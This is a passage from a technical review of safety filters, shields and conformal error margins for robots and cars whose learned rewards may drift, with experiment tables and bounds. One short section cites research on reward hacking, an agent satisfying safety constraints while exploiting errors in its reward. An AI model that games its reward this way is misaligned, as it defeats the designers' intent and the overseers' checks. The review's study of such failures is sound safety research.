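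The adjustable robot had no collisions in 3,300 trips, which suggests a true collision rate below about 0.1% in these conditions. The penalty cannot be the only reason, because two robots trained on the same rewards with a simpler method collided on 53% and 44% of trips. When de Heuvel and colleagues removed the person's position from the adjustable robot's inputs, so that it had to rely on its laser scanner, it collided on 2.7% of trips.

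The protection also depends on scale, as with any penalty inside a reward. Each adjustable term lies between −10 and 0 per step, and the weights sum to one. With all the weight on saving time, a collision reduces the total reward by the same amount as 100 steps (20 seconds) of delay, and the controller also loses the reward for completing the rest of the trip. The experiment varied the weights within a fixed range, so it did not test a change of scale.

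Dance and Choi (2020), of NAVER Labs, describe a robot that delivers drinks in a café. Its maximum speeds and accelerations are hard limits on its commands, kept outside its reward. They argue that such limits are very hard to impose through a reward. People's preferences set the values of these limits, but only within a range that an expert chose in advance. Five people answered a total of 100 questions about which of two drives suited the café better. In a later comparison, they preferred the resulting settings to random ones in 28 of 30 pairs.

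If preferences drift in this design, the limits can move only within the expert's bounds, but that can still affect safety. If the expert allows top speeds from 0.5 to 1 m/s and the robot brakes at 1 m/s², its stopping distance from top speed ranges from 12.5 cm to 50 cm. A minimum gap that is adequate for a cautious user may therefore be too short for an impatient one. The café robot has no minimum gap. It receives a penalty for heading too quickly towards others, and users' preferences also influence the size of that penalty.

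### Why a policy can come to rely on its filter

A filter that corrects every unsafe command also hides the consequences of those commands from the policy. In the earlier car example, with a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the least restrictive filter limited acceleration to 0.24 m/s². Requests for 0.3 m/s² and 0.6 m/s² therefore produce the same acceleration, gap and reward, so training does not favor the milder request. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares training with a perfect filter to learning in a "bubble-wrapped" environment.

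Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of training with a filter. The learner can treat the filter as part of the environment, or it can include the filter's calculation in the policy and backpropagate through it. Aliasing did more harm in the second arrangement, because the gradient disappears in the direction the filter blocks. A common remedy is to reduce the reward in proportion to the size of each correction. With a suitable remedy, either arrangement could perform well.

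This penalty puts part of the safety design back into the reward. If someone retrains the reward without it, or the rest of the reward grows much larger, the policy may start outputting unsafe commands again. The filter would still block them, but it would act more often.

A policy that relies on a filter becomes dangerous when someone removes it. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robots to cross a shared space, with a filter that prevented every collision. When they tested the policies without the filter, those trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, collided in 98.3% of episodes. Carr and colleagues' agents did far better when their shield was suddenly removed, perhaps because they could keep learning without it. Their shield also blocked actions before the agent chose, so it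 did not cause aliasing.

### Building the filter into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues wanted to remove the filter because it requires the position and intended action of every robot, and because each calculation for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between commands. They therefore trained the policy to imitate the filter, a process called *distillation*. Filtered training rarely produces near-collisions, so they constructed such situations and used the filter to compute the correct response to each.

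The table gives the share of episodes with a collision after the filter was removed. All the policies were trained with three robots and four obstacles, and were also tested with 16 robots and two obstacles. Unlike SAC, implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns only from actions the robots carried out.

| Training method | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
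| IQL and distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% |

With three robots, distillation removed all the collisions. In the larger group, the policy that had learned only from the filter collided less often than the two that had also learned from a reward. Each figure comes from 300 episodes and only three training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. But the pattern held when the researchers gave the reward more weight relative to distillation. The share of robots that reached their goals rose from 93.2% to as much as 97.9%, still with no collisions among three robots, but collisions in the larger group became more common.

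By contrast, the reward had no effect on the number of violations when the shield or filter remained in place. Once a designer distils the filter into the policy, the reward and the safety rule both shape that policy and can conflict, so a change in the reward can make it less safe.

Gadipudi and colleagues prove a bound on the risk. For robots whose velocity the controller sets directly, the probability of a collision with a given object at any one step is at most

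C × E[ν²] / (αρ)²

Here ν is the amount by which the policy's command violates the filter's condition, and E[ν²] is the average of its square over the situations used for distillation. The safety margin is ρ, and α describes how quickly the filter lets a robot approach that margin. C measures how well the training covered the situations the robots later meet. If they meet some kind of situation ten times as often as it appeared in the distillation data, C is at least 10. A retrained reward changes both the policy and the situations the robots meet, so designers would have to measure ν and C again after each retraining.

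In the main tests, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes with up to three robots. Policies that received information about the whole scene had collisions in 7.3% or 8.3% of episodes in the hardest setting, depending on how the robots moved. In 17 of 18 flights with three or five small quadrotors and no filter, all the quadrotors reached their goals without contact.

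### Filters that take a robot into unfamiliar situations

A filter that stays in place can still disrupt the robot's task. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) studied robot arms that learn tasks from human demonstrations performed without a safety filter. If a filter later pushes the arm aside to avoid someone, the arm can end up in a position that no demonstration included, and the policy may be unable to continue.

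In one task, a robot had to put red blocks in a box while a person removed green ones from the same table. Römer and colleagues ran 30 trials with each method. Without a filter, the robot completed 77% of trials but was in an unsafe state 67% of the time. With a control barrier function, which changed its movements to keep it away from the person, it completed only 43%. With a filter that slowed or stopped it along its intended path, it completed 80% and was never in an unsafe state. Averaged over four combinations of task and policy, braking along the path reduced the time in unsafe states from 56% to zero and left task success about the same.

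Braking worked well partly because the policy's inputs were camera images and joint angles, with no measure of speed, so moving slowly along a familiar path still produced familiar inputs. A car-following controller lacks this advantage because its inputs include its own speed and the gap. When a filter brakes, it changes both, even though the car stays in its lane. This may bring the car to a combination of speed and gap that the driver rarely or never used, where the data provide little evidence of the driver's preference. The filter can keep the car safe there, but the controller may then follow a poorly estimated reward.

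### The missing experiment

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit an error in its reward. It suggests combining a defence against wrong rewards with a safety constraint, but doesn't test the combination. A limited literature search found no experiment that combines a drifting learned reward, a fixed constraint and noisy sensors. Carr and colleagues' test with a second reward partly fits because some of their simulated worlds had noisy sensors, but their shields accounted for the noise.

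Drift and sensor errors may make each other worse. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes a similar effect in software that picks the highest-scoring of many sampled outputs. If a safety filter wrongly accepts some outputs, stronger selection for reward can make the software more likely to choose them. A car whose reward favours short gaps might likewise spend more time in situations where its sensor overestimates the gap.

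A simulation of the car-following controller could test this. It might use the settings below and run every combination in the same traffic, including hard braking by the car ahead.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Learned reward | the original; three with successively shorter preferred gaps; the shortest again, multiplied by ten |
| Safety rule | none; a limit on expected cost; a filter that assumes exact sensors; a filter with a margin for sensor error |
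| Sensors | exact; errors within the margin; occasional larger errors, more common at short range |

The researchers would fix each safety rule before changing the reward, then let the planner adapt fully to each new reward. They would record the true and measured gaps and count interventions, stuck states and collisions. If 3,000 trips with one combination produced no violations, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000 trips. Testing all 60 combinations this way would take 180,000 trips, or 3,000 hours of simulated driving if each trip lasted a minute.

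With exact sensors, either filter should prevent every violation under all five rewards, provided that its model covers the traffic. A violation would point to a mistake in the model or the software. Tests with occasional larger sensor errors are more informative. If violations increase only in proportion to interventions, the new reward just makes the filter intervene more often. A faster increase means that the car is also entering situations where the filter is less reliable.

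## Simulations in which the constraint depends on unreliable perception or prediction

A safety rule can be correct and still fail if the software that applies it misreads a camera image or wrongly predicts where someone will walk. Designers can allow for such errors by measuring past ones and adding a margin. But a drifted reward can change how the car drives, and a margin based on errors from its earlier driving may then be too small.

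### Turning past errors into a margin

*Conformal prediction* uses a record of past errors to set a margin that new errors will exceed only with a chosen probability, ε. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, give the standard rule. Sort K past errors, called the calibration data, from smallest to largest. The margin is the error at position

⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this position is greater than K, no finite margin is large enough.

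Suppose engineers compare a car's distance sensor with the true gap 99 times and accept a 10% chance that the next error will exceed the safety margin. They set the margin at the 90th smallest error. If the next error arises under the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 and therefore within the margin.

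This argument works for any sensor and any pattern of errors. But it assumes that the old and new errors are *exchangeable*, meaning they were equally likely to occur in any order. Errors recorded in one kind of traffic may not be exchangeable with errors in another.

### A shield that acts on a set of states

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. The network outputs a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%, if the new images are exchangeable with the calibration images.

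The conformal shield permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. If the network is so uncertain that the set includes positions near both edges of the taxiway, for example, the shield blocks turns in both directions. A larger set makes the shield stricter, and if no action is safe for every state, the aircraft is stuck.

Scarbro and colleagues use a probabilistic shield to decide which actions are safe in each state. The shield estimates each action's risk of leading to a forbidden state within a fixed number of steps, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. Earlier versions compared this risk with that of the safest action in the same state, so they always allowed at least one action, even if it was very dangerous. Scarbro and colleagues instead use the same risk limit, p, in every state, which rules out such actions but can leave the controller with no allowed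 action.

### How a small risk per step adds up

With a uniform limit, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the risk of reaching a forbidden state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The bound holds for any policy that takes only permitted actions, so it holds however the reward drifts. It assumes that the starting state is safe, the controller never gets stuck, and perception is perfect. Scarbro and colleagues leave a bound for imperfect perception to future work, so the conformal shield does not yet have one.

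Even with perfect perception, the bound can be very weak. The table gives the total risk it allows.

| Limit per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 96% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

Scarbro and colleagues show with an example that no tighter bound holds in general. In the example, a controller can always stay safe, but one of its actions leads to a forbidden state with probability p. The shield permits this action at every step because it assumes the controller will behave safely afterwards. Looking further ahead does not help, because the shield still makes the same assumption.

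The example also shows how much the reward can affect safety behind a probabilistic shield. A controller with an accurate reward might always choose the safe action and run no risk. If p is 10% and the reward drifts until the controller always prefers the risky action, the controller has a 96% chance of failing within 30 steps, even though the shield works as designed at every step. A car that takes 3,600 steps an hour would need a limit of about 3 in a million per step to keep the hourly risk below 1%.

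### The taxiing simulation

Scarbro and colleagues tested the conformal shield in a simulation of an aircraft following a taxiway's centreline, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They placed the robot at random positions, collected 5,500 images and used 15% of them for calibration. The network had to distinguish 15 states, one for each combination of five positions across the taxiway and three headings. At each step the controller chose to go straight, left or right, and the aircraft executed the command correctly 90% of the time. A run failed if the aircraft left the taxiway or turned too far.

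The researchers recorded how often the network produced each set of estimates in each true state. A program called a model checker then used these frequencies to calculate the probability of every outcome over up to 30 steps, rather than estimating the risk from sample runs. They repeated the calculation for three policies, which chose the safest permitted action, a random permitted action, or the permitted action that made failure most likely over the whole run.

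With the same shield, no drifted reward could cause more failures than the worst-case policy. This upper bound is somewhat too high, because the model lets the policy use the aircraft's true state, which a real controller would not know.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.5% made failure less likely, but it also enlarged the sets of states and left the aircraft stuck more often. The conformal shield generally reduced failures compared with a shield that relied on a single estimate. It could also complete more runs at 95% confidence, but it completed fewer at higher levels because the aircraft got stuck so often. Failure still became more likely as runs got longer.

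### From the reward to the sensors

The conformal guarantee is an average over the situations in the calibration data. Suppose a car's distance errors stay within the margin 95% of the time at long range but only 45% of the time at short range. If 90% of the calibration data comes from long range, the overall figure is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

Now suppose the learned reward drifts towards shorter gaps and the car spends 80% of its time at short range. The figure becomes

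0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 45% = 55%

This control-induced shift breaks the guarantee because the new situations are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, even though the sensor is no worse at any given distance.

Scarbro and colleagues recognise this problem. Their calibration images did not come from runs with the shielded controller, and they suggest collecting new images with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating. The model checker's calculation is less vulnerable to the shift than the guarantee is, because it uses separate error frequencies for each state.

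Simulations by Binny and Dixit show how inaccurate a one-time calibration can become after a controller changes. Small vehicles crossed a circle towards the opposite side, and each predicted the others' paths. The researchers collected 1,000 calibration runs with no margin for prediction errors, then added the margin those runs implied. The margin changed how each vehicle drove, and the others reacted. The table compares this one-time calibration with recalibrating and retraining the predictor several times. A trip succeeded if the vehicle arrived within 30 seconds without a collision.

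| Simulation | Calibration | Target for misses | Actual misses | Runs with a collision | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | once | 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles | repeated | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three vehicles | once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles | repeated | 10% | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

With two vehicles, the one-time margin was too cautious, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three vehicles, all using margins, the one-time margin was far too small. The direction of the error would have been hard to guess. The three-vehicle result also shows that a miss does not always cause a collision, because a wrong prediction does no harm if the vehicles are far apart.

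In these tests, the new margin changed the controller, but retraining the reward would change it too. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states more generally that a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next policy.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, found an even larger effect in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The car's prediction ignored this reaction. A margin calibrated only once should have contained the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs, but it did so in almost none. Their remedy is to recalibrate after each change of policy and use

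new margin = latest calibrated margin + B × change in the car's commands

where B is an upper limit on how strongly the person's path responds to the car. This kept the figure at its 90% target, with a margin of about 0.78 compared with 0.54 for the one-time calibration.

The extra term depends on how much the commands change, not why, so it should also work when a new reward causes the change, although the experiments did not test this. Finding B could be difficult, because a tiny difference in the car's speed may determine whether a pedestrian steps out or waits, and no modest value of B covers that.

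A calibration can remain valid after the policy changes. In a second simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, one small aircraft flew among five others, and every method they compared avoided all collisions. The other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions among neighbours that also avoided them, so their behaviour changed little when the first aircraft's margin changed.

Designers can also limit how far an optimised policy moves from a starting policy known to be safe, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does. In a personalised car, this would limit how quickly a retrained reward can change the driving, but the car would adapt to the driver more slowly.

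### Measuring the errors separately in each state

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) count how often the perception software gives each reading in each true state, rather than relying on an average over situations. From these counts, they calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each reading in each state, and the shield accounts for every value in the interval. A POMDP that uses such ranges in place of exact probabilities is called an *interval POMDP*.

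In the car example, the sensor's error rate at short range is the same whether the car spends 10% or 80% of its time there. A change of reward alters how often the car visits each state but not the error-rate intervals, so the method resists control-induced shift. It also accounts for the designers' uncertainty about rarely visited states. If the sensor made no errors in 1,000 readings at long range, the 95% interval for its error rate is 0 to 0.4%. If it made none in 10 readings at short range, the interval is 0 to 31%, so the shield is stricter there.

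This protection depends on how finely the designers divide the states. If a single state covered all gaps from 0 to 24 m, as one range in the car-following controller's reward does, a drifted reward could lead the controller to close the gap from 20 m to 5 m without leaving that state. If the sensor's error rate changed as the gap closed, the measured interval for the whole state could be wrong.

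While it runs, the shield keeps a range of beliefs instead of a single belief. Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states that do not change. At first, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The software then gives a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. Bayes' rule gives the lowest and highest possible probabilities of state 1:

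lowest = (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

highest = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.87

The shield permits an action if its lowest possible probability of being safe is at least a threshold, β. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield permits it when β is 0.5 and blocks it when β is 0.6. A *single-belief* shield, which uses one value for each probability, would calculate 0.73 from the midpoints of the ranges and permit the action in both cases. A shield based on the belief support would block it at any threshold, because state 2 remains possible.

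With more than two states, the exact set of possible beliefs quickly becomes too complicated to track. Scarbro and Mangal therefore calculate a simpler set that contains it, which they call an envelope. The envelope includes every belief that the intervals allow, but it may also include impossible ones, which can make the shield stricter than necessary.

They prove that the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least

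(βγ)^H

where γ is the smallest probability that an action suited to the true state keeps the system in the safe set. This holds if all the true reading probabilities lie within their intervals, which the designers can make as likely as they wish by collecting more data or widening the intervals. As with the probabilistic shield's bound, it covers any policy that takes only permitted actions, but it weakens quickly over time. In the taxiing model, called TaxiNet, γ is 1. With β = 0.95 the bound guarantees safety in only 36% of 20-step runs, although the aircraft avoided failure in 66% of simulated ones. To guarantee 99%, β would have to be 0.9995.

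### When the sensors themselves change

A deployment shift changes the probability of a reading in a given state, for instance because of rain or a dirty lens. The bound still applies if the new probability stays within the measured interval. Suppose that in the two-state example, rain raises the probability of the reading in state 2 from at most 0.4 to 0.8. If the probability of state 1 was 0.4 beforehand, it is now

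(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.37

The shield still calculates a minimum of 0.54. With β = 0.5, it permits an action that has only a 37% chance of being safe.

Collecting more data in the same conditions does not solve this problem and can make it worse. If the software misreads 10 of 100 images, the 95% interval for its error rate is 5 to 18%, which would include an error rate of 15% in the rain. If it misreads 100 of 1,000 images, the interval narrows to 8 to 12% and no longer includes that rate. The intervals measure uncertainty due to limited data, so they account for bad weather only by chance. A designer who wants protection against rain has to collect images in the rain or deliberately widen the intervals.

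### Fewer crashes and more stuck runs

Scarbro and Mangal compared their envelope shield with other shields in simulated runs that ended when they failed, got stuck or reached the time limit. TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 possible readings. In Obstacle, a robot must avoid certain squares of a grid, and its sensor gives only three readings for 50 states.

The table shows results with error probabilities that were drawn at random from within the intervals for each run. For each shield, it uses the threshold that gave the fewest failures in 200 runs. The support-based shield, designed by Carr and colleagues, ignores the sizes of the probabilities and has no threshold.

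| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| TaxiNet | single-belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | support-based | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Obstacle | envelope | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| Obstacle | single-belief | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Obstacle | support-based | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The support-based shield blocked nearly every action in both tasks. In TaxiNet it had no winning belief support, so the theorem that it prevents every violation did not apply.

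The envelope shield's advantage over the single-belief shield is clearer in Obstacle than in TaxiNet. The 95% confidence intervals for their failure rates overlap only in TaxiNet, where choosing the best of nine thresholds after the runs also favours lucky results. The envelope shield failed in 25.5% of TaxiNet runs with a threshold of 0.90 but in 34% with the stricter threshold of 0.95, which suggests that chance played a part. In a further TaxiNet test, with error probabilities chosen to cause failures, the best results were 27% failed and 19.5% stuck for the envelope shield, and 29.5% failed and 0.5% stuck for the single-belief shield, which most designers would prefer.

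Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on what happens after a controller gets stuck. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop and wait for a person to take over, but a car at 30 m/s needs a fallback, which could also cause a crash. The simulations did not include a fallback, so every stuck run counts as free of failure.

Suppose a fraction f of stuck runs in Obstacle would have ended in a crash. The total crash rates are then

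envelope: 5.5% + 80.5% × f

single-belief: 16% + 52.5% × f

The envelope shield is safer only if f is below 37.5%. By the same calculation, the support-based shield is safer than the envelope shield only if f is below about 24%. A strict shield therefore needs a reliable fallback, and designers should test the shield and fallback together.

Scarbro and Mangal also tested the conformal shield on TaxiNet, with different perception data. At its highest confidence level, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. At its lowest, 75% failed and none got stuck. On the same data, the envelope shield failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%. The conformal shield balances safety and progress less well partly because it uses only the current image, whereas the envelope shield also uses earlier readings and actions. This comparison assumed no distribution shift, so it did not test the envelope shield's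 main theoretical advantage.

If each reading nearly identifies the state, the choice of shield hardly matters. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, every shield tested failed in at most 3% of runs and never got stuck. The envelope calculation was impractical there because the model had 82 states, and even with TaxiNet's 16 states it took 83 milliseconds per decision. That is fast enough for a controller that acts once a second, but a realistic model of traffic would have far more states.

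Scarbro and Mangal used one trained controller for each task and kept the error probabilities within the intervals, so they didn't test the shields with a drifted reward or in conditions outside the measured range.

### Keeping a distance from recorded pedestrians

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu et al., 2024) tested a fixed minimum distance in a more realistic setting. A simulated robot crossed a grid while pedestrians followed tracks recorded in real public places. A neural network predicted each pedestrian's position over the next three steps, and a shield blocked actions that could bring the robot closer to a pedestrian than 0.5 grid cells plus a margin for prediction errors.

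The margin comes from *adaptive conformal prediction*, which recalibrates continually from recent errors. It replaces the fixed miss probability ε with a working value, a, and updates it after every step:

a(next) = a + η(δ − miss)

Here δ is the target miss rate, η is a small step size, and "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers *a*, which tends to widen the margin, and a step without a miss raises *a* slightly.

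In the researchers' worked example, δ is 0.05, η is 0.0008 and a is 0.0495. A step without a miss raises a to 0.04954, while a miss lowers it to 0.04874. Either way, the margin is the largest of the last 30 errors. The margin would become the second-largest error only after about 375 steps without a miss. With these settings, the margin adapts mainly because old errors drop out of the 30-step window.

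This method does not need exchangeability. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average miss rate = δ + (a at the start − a at the end) / (ηT)

The last term shrinks as T grows because a cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. The margin becomes infinite and misses stop if a falls too low, while the margin disappears and nearly every error is a miss if a rises too high. The average miss rate therefore approaches 5% even if a drifted reward changes the robot's behaviour.

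The guarantee covers only the long-run average. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes the same limitation in a newer adaptive method. In the worked example, the controller could have about 22 more misses than the target allows before the margin became infinite, so a 100-step trip could contain 27 misses instead of five.

Sheng, Yu and colleagues ran each planner 100 times in each setting. The table shows their most crowded scene, with 200 pedestrians, and a less crowded one outside a hotel, with 55. The fifth column gives the approximate number of seconds per trip spent too close, calculated by multiplying the average trip time by the average share of time spent too close.

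| Pedestrians | Planner | Share of time at a safe distance | Trip time | Time too close per trip | Mean closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | no shield | 0.895 | 39.6 s | 4.2 s | 0.22 |
| 200 | shield, no margin | 0.931 | 65.7 s | 4.5 s | 0.20 |
| 200 | shield and margin | 0.951 | 74.3 s | 3.6 s | 0.25 |
| 55 | no shield | 0.921 | 20.2 s | 1.6 s | 0.36 |
| 55 | shield, no margin | 0.957 | 20.3 s | 0.9 s | 0.48 |
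| 55 | shield and margin | 0.982 | 20.3 s | 0.4 s | 0.60 |

In the crowded scene, the shield with a margin met its target of keeping the robot at a safe distance 95% of the time. But the robot's closest approach averaged 0.25 grid cells, half the required distance, so at least half of the trips must have breached it. The share of time at a safe distance also makes the shield look more effective than it was, because trips took almost twice as long as without a shield. The time spent too close fell only from about 4.2 to 3.6 seconds per trip. In the quieter scene, the shield cut that time by about three quarters without slowing the robot.

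The pedestrians' positions were fully observed, and only the robot's own position was uncertain. These results therefore concern errors in predicting people's movements, and a robot that also had to detect people with a camera would probably do worse. The pedestrians were recorded and could not react to the robot, so the simulations did not include the kind of shift that undermined Binny and Dixit's one-time calibration.

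Sheng, Yu and colleagues kept the robot's reward the same throughout. A reward that led the robot along the edge of the permitted area would probably cause more breaches, because it would leave less room for prediction errors.

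## Tests with position errors and changed dynamics on simulated and real robots

A safety filter for continuous commands relies on an estimate of the gap. If its designers assume the sensor is wrong by at most 1.5 m, the filter must keep the estimated gap at 3.5 m or more to enforce a 2 m rule between two cars at the same speed. If the sensor then overestimates the gap by 2 m, the true gap can be 1.5 m without the filter detecting a violation.

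Such an error does no harm while the learned reward keeps the car 30 m back. If the reward drifts towards very short gaps, the car settles at an estimated gap of 3.5 m, and overestimating the gap by more than 1.5 m then breaks the rule.

Errors in speed can matter more than errors in position. If the controller estimates a car's closing speed as 5 m/s when it is actually 6 m/s, the distance it calculates for matching speeds at its braking limit will be 9.2 m too short.

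### A barrier condition that allows for error

The barrier function for the car-following controller was its spare distance, h = gap − 2 − w² / (2 × 0.6), where w is the closing speed. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, give a general condition for filters that work from an estimate:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) − ρ ≥ 0

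The estimated state is x̂ and the command is u. L_f h is the rate at which h would change without any command, and L_g h × u is the change the command adds to that rate. The term α(h) sets how fast h may fall and is zero at the edge of the safe set. The last term, ρ, allows for estimation error. Without ρ, the condition is the ordinary barrier condition in continuous time.

For a car behind another that holds its speed, with α(h) = 0.5h as an invented setting, the condition becomes

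−w − (w / 0.6)u + 0.5h − ρ ≥ 0

Methods differ in how they choose ρ. Rober and colleagues' exact version finds the lowest value of L_f h + α(h) among all states within the error bound, and sets ρ to the difference between that value and the value at the estimated state. The table applies this method to an estimated gap of 30 m and an estimated closing speed of 5 m/s.

| Possible error in gap | Possible error in closing speed | ρ | Braking required |
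|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 | 0.17 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | none | 0.75 | 0.26 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 3.44 | 0.58 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 1 m/s | 6.33 | 0.93 m/s² |

The last row requires more braking than the car can produce. In the worst case, the car has already left the safe set, so no filter could guarantee the 2 m gap. Rober and colleagues note that a system with a valid ordinary barrier function may have no valid measurement-robust one, especially when errors are large. In that case, designers need a better sensor, stronger brakes or a filter that acts earlier.

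The exact version has one gap, because it calculates the command's effect only at the estimated state. This does little harm when the robot brakes. But when the robot steers around an obstacle, the estimate may place it to the right of the obstacle's centre while it is really to the left, and turning right then brings it closer to the obstacle. Rober and colleagues derive a check that the software can run after choosing a command. If the command passes, the barrier condition holds for every state within the error bound.

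Requiring the command to be safe for every possible state from the outset would close this gap. But if the robot could be on either side of the obstacle, no single turn works for both cases, so the robot slows down or stops in front of the obstacle.

The researchers also trained a neural network to supply ρ. They trained it first to imitate the exact version, and then on simulated runs with penalties for both violations and unnecessary corrections. The neural network version has no formal guarantee.

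The comparison used a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle of radius 0.25 m, with 1,000 runs for each filter at each noise setting. The error in the position estimate stayed constant during each run. The table shows part of the results.

| Filter | Collisions, noise 0.1 | Collisions, noise 0.3 | Time to goal, noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 81.9% | 4.33 s |
| ordinary barrier | 0.1% | 17.7% | 4.50 s |
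| fixed allowance | 0% | 3.8% | 4.54 s |
| safe for every possible state | 0% | 0% | 4.68 s |
| exact version | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s |
| learned version | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s |

The ordinary barrier almost never failed at the lower noise setting, but it failed in more than one run in six at the higher one. The filter that required safety in every possible state had no collisions, but it timed out in 2% of runs at the higher setting.

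### Barriers that use the whole belief

A fixed error bound doesn't use the information that some errors are more likely than others. A *belief barrier function* does. The simplest kind assumes normally distributed errors and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation, σ:

h = estimated gap − minimum gap − κσ

The allowance is again 1.5 m with σ = 0.5 m and κ = 3, but it shrinks when the sensor is more precise and grows when the estimate is less certain.

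Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, avoid the assumption of normal errors by representing the belief with thousands of particles. They set B = 1/h, which becomes very large near the edge of the safe set. Each protected particle has to satisfy

(rise in B from motion and the command) + (average rise in B from random disturbances) ≤ α(h)

The filter ranks the particles by the lowest value of h each has had since the last measurement, and protects enough of the safest ones to cover the chosen probability. With 8,000 particles and an accepted risk of 1%, it protects 7,921 and ignores the 79 that came closest to danger. A shield based on the belief support would have to protect all 8,000.

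The proof covers the time between two measurements. Over M such intervals, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is (1 − δ)^M, where δ is the accepted risk per interval. At five measurements a second and a risk of 1%, this falls to 61% after ten seconds. A guarantee of 99% over the same ten seconds would require a risk of 0.02% per interval, and the filter would then have to protect all 8,000 particles. (The formula that the researchers print for this conversion omits a subtraction and would allow 8.8% per interval.)

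The guarantee also assumes that the particles are independent samples from the correct belief, that the filter always finds an acceptable command, and that a new measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe. The last assumption could fail if a measurement is surprising.

### Planning for the next correction to the estimate

A new measurement can instantly reduce the estimated gap from 3.5 m to 3 m, even though neither car has done anything unusual. A filter already at its limit has no margin for the next correction.

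*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) includes these corrections when calculating the safe set. It builds on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which finds the states from which a worst-case disturbance could force a collision whatever the controller does. This is the continuous-motion version of working backwards from the forbidden states on the grid of gaps and closing speeds. The paper applies this calculation to the estimate together with its uncertainty, and treats each unexpected measurement as a move by an opponent, within a limit that depends on the uncertainty. It also enlarges the forbidden set by κ standard deviations in the most uncertain direction.

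They tested it in three simulations. In the first, a pursuer with perfect information tries to hit a vehicle that has only a noisy estimate of the pursuer's position. In the second, a quadrotor flies past an obstacle in the worst possible wind. In the third, a car measures its position from a beacon, and the measurements get worse as it drives away. The table gives the results for κ = 3 and, for the pursuit, the middle of three starting uncertainties. Each pursuit figure comes from 7,500 runs and each of the others from 2,000. The two fixed margins correspond to a typical level of uncertainty and the highest level considered.

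| Filter | Pursuit: collisions | Pursuit: runs with an intervention | Quadrotor: collisions | Car: collisions | Car: steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.0% | – | 100% | 93.4% | – |
| plain | 26.9% | 21.1% | 70.8% | 61.3% | 19% |
| typical fixed margin | 8.5% | 55.9% | 0.2% | 0.15% | 29% |
| largest fixed margin | 5.0% | 64.3% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| belief barrier | 5.2% | 60.6% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 40% |
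| estimation-aware | 0.3% | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 29% |

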